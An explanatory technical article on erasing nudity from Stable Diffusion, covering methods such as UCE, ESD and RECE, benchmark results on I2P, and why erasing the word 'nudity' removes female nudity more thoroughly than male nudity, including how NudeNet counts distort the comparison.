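# Erasing male and female nudity as separate concepts in Stable Diffusion

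## How a concept is erased from Stable Diffusion

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the computation it runs, so that it stops depicting a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character, a type of object or sexual content. Many papers call this unlearning. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that became openly available in 2022, especially versions 1.4 and 1.5. To remove sexual content, researchers usually erase the single concept "nudity". They could instead erase "naked woman" and "naked man" separately, which may change both what the erasure removes and what it damages.

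Stable Diffusion can draw nudes because its training data included them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the model's developers trained it on more than 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from the web and kept the images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. The model ships with a filter that withholds explicit pictures after generation, but anyone who runs the code can switch it off, which is a large part of the case for erasure.

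### From a prompt to a picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into three parts. A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A denoising network, the U-Net, then builds the picture in a compressed form called the latent. A decoder expands the latent into a full image.

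The U-Net starts from pure random noise. At each step it predicts how much of the current latent is noise, and the sampler subtracts a little of that prediction. After about 50 steps a picture remains. To make the result follow the prompt closely, the U-Net makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt's embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

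$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, and $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction for the empty prompt. This procedure is classifier-free guidance, and several erasure methods reuse its parts.

The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. For each text embedding $c$, each layer computes a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices learned in training. Each location in the latent supplies a query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Roughly, the key determines where in the image a word has an effect, and the value determines what the word contributes there. Changing $W_k$ and $W_v$ so that "nudity" produces the key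 and value of some harmless text removes the word's effect without changing the text encoder's output.

### What to remove and what to keep

The target concept is what the edit should erase, and it can be defined by a word, a phrase or a set of examples. A retained concept is anything the model should still be able to generate afterwards. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) includes both in the task, which is to suppress the target while preserving the ability to generate the rest.

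Erasure can fail in two ways. Under-removal means target content still appears, as when a model with "nudity" erased still produces naked men. Over-removal means the edit loses or damages retained content, as when a request for a woman in a winter coat produces an empty street. Either failure is easy to avoid alone, since ruining the model prevents under-removal and leaving it unedited prevents over-removal.

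Someone has to list the concepts to keep, and the list can be short. For its experiments on unsafe content, *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) names six retained concepts (person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench), and neither "woman" nor "man" is among them.

### Three places to intervene

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts erasure methods by whether they act on the training data, the model's weights, or the computation that produces each image.

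Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the standard example of erasing a concept by cleaning the training data. Its developers filtered out explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, an amount of computing that few groups could repeat. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the older model's images and 417 of the newer one's, or 48% fewer.

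Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes while the model is generating an image. At each step, Schramowski and colleagues add a third noise prediction, conditioned on a list of unwanted concepts such as "sexual" and "nudity", and steer the latent away from it. On prompts from the sexual category, the share of images that their classifiers flagged fell from 35% to 6% at the strongest setting. A medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while stronger settings moved towards a dress. Because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, it is easy to apply, but a user with the code can easily remove it.

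A change to the weights is part of the model, so a user who downloads the edited version has no extra step to remove. However, Wu and colleagues note that adversarial prompts can often recover an erased concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a good example because a single formula gives the whole edit.

### A weight edit worked through: UCE

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers with new matrices and do no training at all. Whoever makes the edit supplies three things:

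- a source embedding $c_i$ for each target concept in a set $E$, for instance the embedding of "nudity";
- a destination embedding $c_i^*$ for each, whose output should take the place of the source's;
- a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, with embeddings $c_j$.

Erasing a painter's style might involve mapping it to the word "art". Erasing "nudity" involves mapping it to the empty prompt, so the model should treat the word as if the user had typed nothing.

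Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for one of the original matrices and $W$ for its replacement. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the objective with three terms:

$$\min_W \; T_1 + \lambda_1 T_2 + \lambda_2 T_3$$

$$T_1 = \sum_E \|W^{\text{old}}c_i^* - Wc_i\|^2, \qquad T_2 = \sum_P \|W^{\text{old}}c_j - Wc_j\|^2, \qquad T_3 = \|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2$$

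The first term is small when the new matrix gives "nudity" the output that the old matrix gave the empty prompt. The second is small when the outputs for preserved concepts stay the same. The third is the sum of squared changes over all entries of the matrix, so it penalizes any change. The weights of the second and third terms are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and Gong and colleagues set both to 0.1.

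Every term is quadratic in $W$, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero. Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_E c_i c_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big) = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_E c_i^* c_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big)$$

and multiplying both sides by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_E c_i^* c_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_i c_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}$$

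The formula in the original UCE paper has only the first two terms. With a short list of preserved concepts, however, the matrix on the right would have no inverse, so Gandikota and colleagues add one artificial preserved item along each axis of the embedding space. These items sum to the identity matrix $I$, so the two versions are equivalent when the items are weighted by $\lambda_2$. The full edit takes less than a minute.

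The simplest case shows where side effects come from. Take one target $c$, one destination $c^*$ and an empty preserved set. For the embedding $x$ of any other word, the solution then reduces to

$$Wx = W^{\text{old}}x + \frac{c^T x}{\lambda_2 + \|c\|^2}\,W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)$$

If $x$ is the target itself and $\lambda_2$ is small, the fraction is close to one, and the destination's output almost completely replaces the target's. If $x$ is at right angles to $c$, its output doesn't change. Outputs for other words shift in proportion to their embeddings' overlap with the target's, so an edit aimed at "nudity" also affects related words. The preserved set is meant to prevent this, but it directly protects only the words it lists.

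### The fine-tuning alternative: ESD

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gets its new weights by training. It keeps a frozen copy of the U-Net and adjusts a second copy in 1,000 small updates. The only input is the name of the concept. At each update the frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished image twice, once with the concept ($\epsilon_c$) and once with the empty prompt ($\epsilon_0$). The second copy, when given the concept, learns to match a prediction that points away from it:

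$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}} = \epsilon_0 - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets its strength. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains "car". Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because nude figures often appear even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity. Unlike UCE's objective, ESD's has no term for the concepts to be retained.

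### What came after 2023

UCE and ESD are starting points for later work, which still uses them as baselines. Some later methods refine the training, for instance by adding adversarial prompts or confining the changes to small add-on modules. Others extend the closed-form approach. RECE repeats the UCE edit on embeddings that still produce the erased concept, and SPEED restricts the edit to directions that leave preserved concepts unchanged. A more recent group of methods, which Wu and colleagues survey and add to, leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts a "concept direction" from the cross-attention output during generation. SAeUron also works during generation, but it suppresses selected features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the model's internal activations with a few active features out of many.

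Results on these older models may not carry over to newer ones. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that most erasure methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.x and its U-Net, whereas FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers and a different form of denoising. UCE-style edits to those models have to change the layers where text first enters, rather than the cross-attention layers. *GEM* (2026) reports no UCE result for Stable Diffusion 3 because the researchers could not apply the method there. That model combines the outputs of two kinds of text encoder before the layers that UCE would edit.

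### The usual test

Researchers check for remaining nudity with Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), the set of 4,703 prompts used in the Stable Diffusion 2.0 comparison. Schramowski and colleagues built it from Lexica, an archive of real users' Stable Diffusion prompts. They searched the archive with 26 keywords covering seven categories, including sexual content, and took the prompts of up to 250 images per keyword. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic wording, so the set mainly tests whether the model generates nudity without an explicit request. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check one Stable Diffusion 1.4 image per prompt, and 15.5% of the images contained nudity.

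With thousands of images per model, researchers usually use software to count exposed body parts. NudeNet, one such detector, marks parts such as breasts, buttocks, bellies and feet, and reports a confidence for each. It also labels breasts and genitalia as female or male, and can get this wrong. Studies typically report the total number of parts detected above a confidence threshold, so one image can add several to the count, and a bare foot counts as much as genitalia.

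Researchers usually measure damage to everything else by generating images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption, using a network trained to relate pictures to text, and higher is better. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower means more alike. The comparison set may be real photographs or the unedited model's output, and the choice greatly affects the score. UCE has an FID of 14.84 against real photographs but only 1.82 against the unedited model's images. Unedited Stable Diffusion already has an FID of 14.49 against real photographs.

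The figures below come from two papers that tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the erasure of nudity. Both measure FID against the unedited model.

| Results from | Model | Exposed parts on I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Unedited | 646 | 31.33 | – |
| Gong and colleagues | ESD-u | 121 | 30.45 | 3.73 |
| Gong and colleagues | UCE | 186 | 31.26 | 1.82 |
| Wu and colleagues | Unedited | 612 | 30.96 | – |
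| Wu and colleagues | ESD-u | 113 | 30.03 | 20.51 |
| Wu and colleagues | UCE | 130 | 27.79 | 72.02 |

In both papers, ESD-u leaves fewer exposed body parts than UCE. But UCE has milder side effects than ESD-u in the first paper and far worse ones in the second. The number of test images and the choice of preserved concepts both affect these figures, so it is safest to compare methods only within one paper. COCO averages can also hide serious damage to one concept close to the target, because they cover thousands of images of many kinds of scenes.

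### Unlearning accuracy and retention accuracy

Two further measures put removal and preservation on the same scale, from 0 to 100%. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of the target that has gone. With a detector that counts, it compares the number of detections before and after the edit. Chen and colleagues call this the erasure proportion:

$$\text{UA} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

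By this formula, the counts from Gong and colleagues give UCE a UA of (646 − 186)/646, or 71%, and ESD-u one of 81%.

With a classifier $f$ that names what it recognises, UA is the share of $N$ images from target prompts that the classifier no longer assigns to the target. Retention accuracy (RA) is the share of $M$ images from retained prompts that it still assigns to the right concept $y_j$:

$$\text{UA} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = \text{target}], \qquad \text{RA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

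*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier version on a benchmark of painting styles and objects, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model. It measures retention separately for concepts of the same kind as the target (other styles, if the target is a style) and for concepts of the other kind, then averages the two to get RA. UA alone does not show what replaced the target. After ESD erased an object, the model often drew something like waves or foliage, and each of these pictures counted as a success.

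The benchmark also shows that a method can have a high UA but a low RA. When the target was a style, ESD and UCE both reached a UA of about 98%, but RA was 87% for ESD and 54% for UCE. When the target was an object, ESD had a UA of 92% and an RA of 50%, while UCE had a UA of 94% and an RA of 37%.

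## What the single word "nudity" covers, and what it misses

UCE and ESD both take the concept to erase as text, usually the word "nudity", which doesn't specify a body part or a sex. The edit's effect therefore depends on what Stable Diffusion learned to draw from that word, which in practice is mostly nude women, and on which other words have similar embeddings.

### Choosing the words

Some researchers erase several words rather than just "nudity". Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, erase "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", a list they took from Selective Amnesia, an earlier erasure method. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, target "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" to make the erasure robust to a range of prompts.

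Even a long list can miss something, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy, using information the other words' embeddings had absorbed. Their method, MACE, therefore starts with a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, that gives the words around the target the keys and values they would have had if a generic word had stood in its place. MACE then trains a small add-on module for each target phrase, which weakens the phrase's influence on the parts of the image where the concept appears, and merges the modules into the model.

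Semantic Surgery changes the prompt's embedding before the U-Net starts work and leaves the weights alone. It estimates how strongly each of the four words is present in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps those that score at least 0.5. It joins these into one comma-separated text $p$ and subtracts the result from the prompt's embedding $e$:

$$e' = e - \rho\,[\phi(p) - \phi(\text{""})]$$

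Here $\phi$ is the text encoder and $\rho$ is the highest of the estimated scores. Joining the four words matters because their meanings overlap, and subtracting them one at a time would remove the shared part several times. Xiong and colleagues give the example of erasing gulls and sparrows separately, which removes too much of what makes something a bird.

These lists cover more ways of asking for a nude picture, but not necessarily more kinds of people, since "naked" and "erotic" may be as skewed towards women as "nudity" is.

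*Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) trains a model so that its output for a specific keyword matches the original model's output for a more generic substitute. For example, "Brad Pitt" becomes "a middle aged man", which keeps the person's sex and rough age and drops only his identity. UCE usually replaces "nudity" with the empty prompt, which contains no person. To treat nudity as *Score Forgetting Distillation* treats celebrities, one would have to include the person in both the target and the substitute, for instance by replacing "naked man" with "man".

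The best wording also seems to depend on the model. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) proposes SPACE, a version of UCE that sets most of the edited weights to zero. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both methods could erase the general concept "nudity". Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is much larger, with 340 million weights in its key and value matrices compared with 19 million in version 1.5, and SPACE worked better on it with the target "nude woman" and the substitute "woman with clothes". On Juggernaut-XL, another model of that size, the target "naked" worked well with the same substitute. UCE got worse with these phrases, so Novello and Tonello kept "nudity" for it.

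They noticed this while tuning and did not set out to compare phrases. The phrase that worked best on SDXL, "nude woman", names only women. On the 142 I2P prompts related to nudity, erasing it reduced detections of female breasts and genitals from 25 to 3, and of male ones from 8 to 2. It apparently removed some male nudity too, although eight detections are too few to compare the two rates.

### What lies close to the word

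Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how far the damage from an erasure spreads. They erased one concept at a time by replacing it with the empty prompt. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of each of 25 things, including dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments, and used an image classifier to test whether the things were still recognisable. The erasures mostly damaged closely related concepts. Erasing "English springer", for instance, hurt the other dog breeds much more than it hurt the vehicles. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

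Erasing "nudity" did little harm to the 25 test concepts, except for "bell cote" and "oboe", which the model drew poorly to begin with and which almost any erasure made worse. None of the 25 was a person, so the test did not measure the effect on the concepts closest to "nudity".

Bui and colleagues compared the word "nudity" with the body parts that NudeNet looks for. It was close to "breasts" and "genitalia", which they say explains why erasing "nudity" removes both. Their method searches for a substitute that is near the target without being a synonym, then protects that substitute from damage. During the search it picked "model", "drawing" and "toy", which were all strongly related to "feet" and less so to breasts and genitals. As a result, the edited model kept drawing bare feet while the more sensitive parts disappeared.

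Their discussion doesn't separate male from female body parts. "Breasts" usually refers to women, so the result would be consistent with "nudity" being associated more with women than with men, but it can't establish that.

### Sixty images of "nudity"

While evaluating RECE, their extension of UCE, Gong and colleagues noticed that it was worse at removing male nudity than female nudity, as were most of the methods they compared it with. To see what the target word produces by itself, they then had unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 60 images from the one-word prompt "nudity", three for each of 20 random seeds. NudeNet found 89 female breasts or genitals in these images and 1 male one.

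Their explanation is that Stable Diffusion's concept of "nudity" is biased. If the word produces images of nude women, editing it mainly removes female nudity.

RECE's design carries the bias forward. After a UCE edit has changed each matrix $W_i^{\text{old}}$ into $W_i^{\text{new}}$, RECE looks for a new embedding $c'$ that makes the edited model respond as the original did to "nudity", whose embedding is $c$:

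$$c' = \arg\min_{x}\Big[\lambda\|x\|^2 + \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{old}}c - W_i^{\text{new}}x\|^2\Big]$$

That is, $c'$ is the embedding $x$ that minimizes the bracket, where the sum runs over all the key and value matrices. The first term keeps $c'$ small, which limits the damage to other concepts when RECE erases $c'$. For nudity, RECE runs this cycle three times, each time searching for an embedding that reproduces the original response to "nudity", which was almost entirely female. Gong and colleagues therefore describe the new embedding as biased too.

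A one-word prompt is an extreme case because it doesn't specify who appears in the picture. With the 4,703 I2P prompts, the same unedited model produced 204 female breasts and genitals and 56 male ones, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 89 to 1 for "nudity" alone. So Stable Diffusion 1.4 does draw nude men in response to some longer prompts, but almost never in response to the single word.

### Female and male counts after erasure

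Gong and colleagues list their I2P detections by body part, so it's possible to work out how much nudity each method removed for each sex. UCE, for example, left 31 female breasts and 6 female genitals. That makes 37, down from 204, a cut of 82%. It also left 19 male breasts and 8 male genitals, or 27 in all, down from 56, a cut of 52%. The same sum for the other models gives:

| Model | Female parts left | Cut | Male parts left | Cut |
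|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 204 | – | 56 | – |
| UCE | 37 | 82% | 27 | 52% |
| ESD-u | 15 | 93% | 13 | 77% |
| Concept Ablation (CA) | 7 | 97% | 19 | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 96% | 10 | 82% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 77 | 62% | 37 | 34% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 76% | 4 | 93% |

Five of the six methods removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. The difference is largest for UCE and for CA, a fine-tuning method that changed all of the U-Net's weights in this test. After CA, 19 of the 26 remaining breasts and genitals were male, although the unedited model had produced nearly four times as many female ones as male ones.

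The gap between the sexes is at least as clear for genitals alone, so it doesn't depend on counting a "male breast", a bare chest that many people wouldn't consider nudity. CA reduced detections of female genitals from 21 to 1 and left all 10 detections of male genitals in place. UCE reduced them from 21 to 6 for women and from 10 to 8 for men, and RECE from 21 to 0 for women and from 10 to 4 for men. These numbers are small, and NudeNet sometimes gets the sex wrong, so the exact percentages should be given little weight.

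Selective Amnesia, which fine-tunes the model to replace the target with a chosen substitute, is the exception because it removed more of the male nudity than of the female. Gong and colleagues note this without explaining it. *MACE* repeats Selective Amnesia's own published figures, which show the same pattern, with 99 female detections and no male ones. MACE erases the same four phrases as Selective Amnesia but left 18 female and 16 male detections, so the choice of phrase can't be the only thing that determines which sex an erasure misses.

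### Whether the gap holds for newer methods

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, published a more recent table in June 2026. Their unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 284 female and 49 male detections on I2P. The same calculation gives:

| Method | Female parts left | Cut | Male parts left | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
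| UCE | 40 | 86% | 15 | 69% |
| ESD-u | 30 | 89% | 10 | 80% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 40 | 86% | 29 | 41% |
| MACE | 18 | 94% | 16 | 67% |
| Receler | 20 | 93% | 22 | 55% |
| CPE | 7 | 98% | 5 | 90% |
| SAeUron | 4 | 99% | 1 | 98% |
| SAEmnesia | 13 | 95% | 3 | 94% |
| SAEmnesia with patch replacement | 7 | 98% | 0 | 100% |

The first three rows are identical to those Lu and colleagues published in 2024, so they aren't a new test. The MACE row differs from the 2024 version only in its count of female genitals, which is zero in the newer table and two in the older one. Both papers give a total of 111 exposed parts, which is correct only if those two are counted, so the sum above includes them.

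Two older methods in the full table break the pattern. Forget-Me-Not, a weak eraser, removed 39% of female and 57% of male detections. CA produced more nudity than the unedited model, with 320 female and 74 male detections, despite its strong result in the RECE tests. This contrast suggests that a method's setup can matter as much as the choice of method.

Xiong and colleagues provided a better check by rerunning most of the baselines with the official code. Receler, a fine-tuning method that uses adversarial training, cut female detections by 91% and male ones by 56%. UCE cut them by 90% and 60%, MACE by 88% and 74%, and ESD-u by 94% and 88%. SAFREE, which works during generation, cut them by 93% and 68%. Only Safe Latent Diffusion cut male detections more than female ones, by 100% compared with 75%, which conflicts with both tables above.

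The gap extends well beyond UCE and ESD, but it nearly disappears for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, which are based on sparse autoencoders. Both methods choose features that respond more strongly to examples of the target than to other images, then suppress those features wherever they activate in the picture. Working from the picture may make them less dependent on what the model associates with the word "nudity."

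Low NudeNet counts for both sexes don't prove that a method treats them equally, because the method may have damaged the images, and NudeNet will find neither men nor women in a grey patch. Cassano and colleagues had a vision-language model check the edited pictures for defects such as large grey patches, nearly blank images and ghostly silhouettes. It found defects in 98% of the images that SAEmnesia had altered. Their proposed remedy, patch replacement, overwrites the affected parts of the diffusion model's internal image with other parts of the same image, and it lowered the rate to 39.7%.

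Xiong and colleagues report that Semantic Surgery left a single exposed part across all the I2P images. The detection was of buttocks, which NudeNet doesn't label by sex, so there is no gap between male and female nudity left to measure. Unlike MACE, Semantic Surgery checks the first image with a vision detector and, if the target is detected, repeats the generation with a stronger subtraction. Xiong and colleagues credit this loop with much of the result, which therefore provides little evidence about whether their four words were well chosen.

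### A skewed word or a skewed model

The bias that Gong and colleagues describe could come from the word or from the model as a whole.

A UCE edit affects other phrases in proportion to their overlap with the target. If "nudity" is skewed towards women, so that it overlaps more with "naked woman" than with "naked man", erasing it will remove male nudity less thoroughly than female nudity. In that case, a better choice of words should fix the problem.

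If the model is skewed, the U-Net has learned to draw nude women more readily than nude men, whatever the wording, and some male nudity arises in ways that a text edit doesn't prevent. Xiong and colleagues point out that an image network can add things the text never mentions, such as trees when the prompt asks for a road. Similarly, a prompt for a wrestler or a Greek statue might produce a bare male body without mentioning nudity. Changing the target phrase would then help much less.

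The 60-image test can't separate these explanations, because every picture depends on both the word and the network. Comparing it with I2P, which used the same network, helps a little. The ratio of female to male detections was 89 to 1 for the bare word and 3.6 to 1 for users' prompts, which suggests that the word adds its own skew. However, the I2P prompts themselves affect the mix of men and women, while a one-word prompt leaves it to the network's defaults.

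Stable Diffusion 2.1 provides some evidence against blaming the word alone. Like version 2.0, it produces less nudity because its training images were filtered, and nobody erased the word from it. In the counts from Gong and colleagues, it produced 34% fewer female detections than version 1.4 and 23% fewer male ones. Xiong and colleagues found reductions of 52% and 12%. In the table from Lu and colleagues, female detections fell by 35% and male detections rose by 20%. Male and female detections can therefore change unequally even when no word is targeted. These results don't show that the U-Net is responsible, since the filter may have caught nude women more often than nude men, and versions 1.4 and 2.1 differ in other ways.

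Researchers could prompt the unedited model with "nudity", "naked person", "naked woman" and "naked man", using the same seeds. If "naked person" produced women as often as "nudity" did, the skew would not be limited to one word. If "naked man" reliably produced nude men, that would show the model can draw them when prompted. Researchers could also easily compute the overlap between "nudity" and each of the other phrases from the text encoder, without generating any images.

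The most direct test is to change only the target. Researchers would erase "nudity" from one model and a pair of phrases naming both sexes from another, using the same method and strength, then test both on the same I2P prompts. If the second model reduced male nudity as much as female nudity, the wording was the cause of the gap. If the reduction in male nudity was still much smaller, the cause would more likely be the network, or prompts that lead to male nudity without mentioning it.

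## How male and female nudity are counted

The tables above use one set of NudeNet labels for male nudity and another for female nudity. How to interpret the gap between the two depends on what the labels cover, how researchers turn the detector's output into a count, and how often the detector is wrong about each sex.

### From a score to a count

Each NudeNet detection has a box around part of the picture, a label for the body part and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The labels for breasts and genitals specify male or female. The other relevant labels, for exposed buttocks, anuses, bellies, armpits and feet, do not, so a naked man seen from behind adds to the total but not to the male count. Gong and colleagues report 646 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 386 (60%) have labels that don't specify sex.

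For a label $\ell$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$, the count is

$$N_\ell(\tau) = \sum_i \sum_{d \in D(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[\text{label}(d) = \ell \text{ and } s_d \geq \tau]$$

where $D(x_i)$ is the list of detections for image $x_i$ and $s_d$ is the score of detection $d$. Suppose a picture has three detections, with scores of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.45 counts all three, 0.6 counts two and 0.75 counts one. All three thresholds are in use. Gong and colleagues set 0.6 for their body-part counts, following the I2P default, and 0.45 for their tests with adversarial prompts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, set 0.75.

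Some papers count images with exposed body parts rather than the parts themselves. Gandikota and colleagues report 796 such images in the ESD paper, while Gong and colleagues report only 646 exposed parts from the same model and prompts. The 796 images must contain at least 796 exposed parts, so the detector settings probably differed.

Other tests use the detections to classify each image as explicit or not, and the choice of labels can leave out one sex. Kim, Lee and colleagues call an image explicit if a female breast, female genitals, buttocks or an anus scores above 0.75. The list has no male labels, so a frontal picture of a naked man would not count as explicit. Their own method, ReCARE, produced no explicit images out of 440 by this rule. Their separate count of body parts over the full I2P set includes 22 detections of male genitals for ReCARE.

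### The prompt, the person and the label

The "male" in "male nudity" can refer to the sex named in the prompt, the apparent sex of the person in the picture, or the sex in the label NudeNet gives a body part. These three usually agree.

Gong and colleagues use it for the number of parts with a male label. Kim, Jung and colleagues test SAEParate, a method based on sparse autoencoders. They use the prompts "naked woman" and "naked man" to choose which features to suppress, then measure the effect with NudeNet's labels on images from I2P prompts, which rarely contain an explicit request for nudity. This test can show that male-labelled parts became rarer in those images, but it doesn't directly measure what the edited model generates when a user asks for a naked man.

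Even a gender-neutral prompt may produce mostly women. Kim, Lee and colleagues generated 500 images from "a photo of a nude person" and used CLIP to find the words that best matched them. Their published examples include "woman", "lady", "girl", "goddess" and "her", but no male words. They filtered out words too close to "nudity" or too far from it, which may have removed some male words. Still, the list suggests that the skew towards women isn't limited to the word "nudity".

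Finally, NudeNet may label a body part as the wrong sex. If it labels a shirtless man's chest as a female breast, one detection moves from the male count to the female count. The total stays the same, so readers can't use it to detect the mistake.

### Four counts of the same model

Papers report widely different amounts of male and female nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any erasure. The table below also includes a count from *Score Forgetting Distillation*, by Chen and colleagues. The first three rows use all 4,703 I2P prompts, and the last uses only the sexual ones.

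| Results from | Threshold | Female breasts | Female genitals | Male breasts | Male genitals | Female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 0.6 | 183 | 21 | 46 | 10 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | 0.75 | 103 | 12 | 11 | 49 | 1.9 to 1 |
| *Score Forgetting Distillation* | – | 295 | 23 | 21 | 6 | 12 to 1 |
| Kim, Jung and colleagues | – | 316 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 24 to 1 |

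The threshold explains part of the difference between the first two rows. For a fixed set of detections, a higher threshold can only lower the counts. The counts for female breasts and female genitals are both more than 40% lower in the second row, and the count for male breasts is 76% lower. If NudeNet gives male chests lower confidence scores than female breasts, raising the threshold would change the ratio between their counts even if the images stayed the same.

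It can't explain why the count of male genitals rises from 10 to 49. Chance is also an unlikely cause. Different random seeds give different pictures, but if the detections were independent, a count of 10 would typically vary by about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3. The variation would be somewhat larger in practice because one picture can contain several detected parts, but a fivefold increase is far outside that range.

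A different version of the detector is a more plausible explanation. *Score Forgetting Distillation* gives a label as "EXPOSED_BREAST_F", while Kim, Lee and colleagues write "FEMALE_BREAST_EXPOSED", which suggests that different releases of NudeNet are in use. A new release could be much more likely to report male genitals. The table could also have its two male columns swapped by mistake. Switching them would give 49 breasts and 11 genitals, close to the 46 and 10 that Gong and colleagues found. However, the numbers should still be lower at the higher threshold, and nothing else points to a swap. Running both releases on the same images would show how much the version matters.

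The choice of prompts probably contributes to the 24 to 1 ratio. I2P also includes prompts for violence and other shocking content, which may produce bare-chested men who aren't counted when only the sexual prompts are used. But other conditions must also have differed, because Kim, Jung and colleagues found 340 female parts with the subset, while Gong and colleagues found 204 with the full set. A lower threshold, another detector version or more images per prompt could explain the higher count. *Score Forgetting Distillation* also reported a ratio of 12 to 1 with the full set, so the ratio can be high even when the prompts aren't limited to sexual ones.

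The papers still disagree when only genitals are counted. Female detections outnumber male ones by between 2 and 8 to 1 in three of the papers, but male detections outnumber female ones by 4 to 1 in the other. Comparing an unedited count from one paper with an edited count from another therefore makes little sense. Comparing counts before and after erasure within one paper avoids most of these differences, but not the detector's errors.

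### How errors can create a gap

In *Score Forgetting Distillation*, Chen and colleagues found several false positives among the images that NudeNet had flagged as unsafe. In one, generated from a prompt for an impressionistic oil painting, NudeNet reported an exposed anus where there was none. Their other examples mix false positives with correct detections, and include a female breast reported in a symbolist painting and buttocks reported in a painting of fog and a ghost.

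False alarms and missed parts affect the measured reduction differently. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the true numbers of male parts before and after an erasure, $r$ the share that NudeNet finds, and $F$ the number of false alarms. If $r$ and $F$ stay the same after the edit, the measured cut is

$$\text{measured cut} = \frac{r(T_0 - T_1)}{rT_0 + F}$$

If NudeNet raises no false alarms, $r$ cancels, so it could miss half of all male nudity and still give the right percentage reduction. False alarms make the measured reduction too small, because NudeNet still counts them after the edit. The same number of false alarms distorts the result more for men, whose counts are usually smaller.

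Gong and colleagues report that UCE cut female detections by 82% and male detections by 52%. False alarms that remain after the edit could account for part of this gap. If there were 15 of them for each sex, the cuts in correct detections would be 88% and 71%, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 18. For male false alarms alone to explain the entire gap, about 21 of the original 56 male detections would have to be wrong and remain after erasure. That seems like a lot, but someone could check by looking at the 27 male detections that were left.

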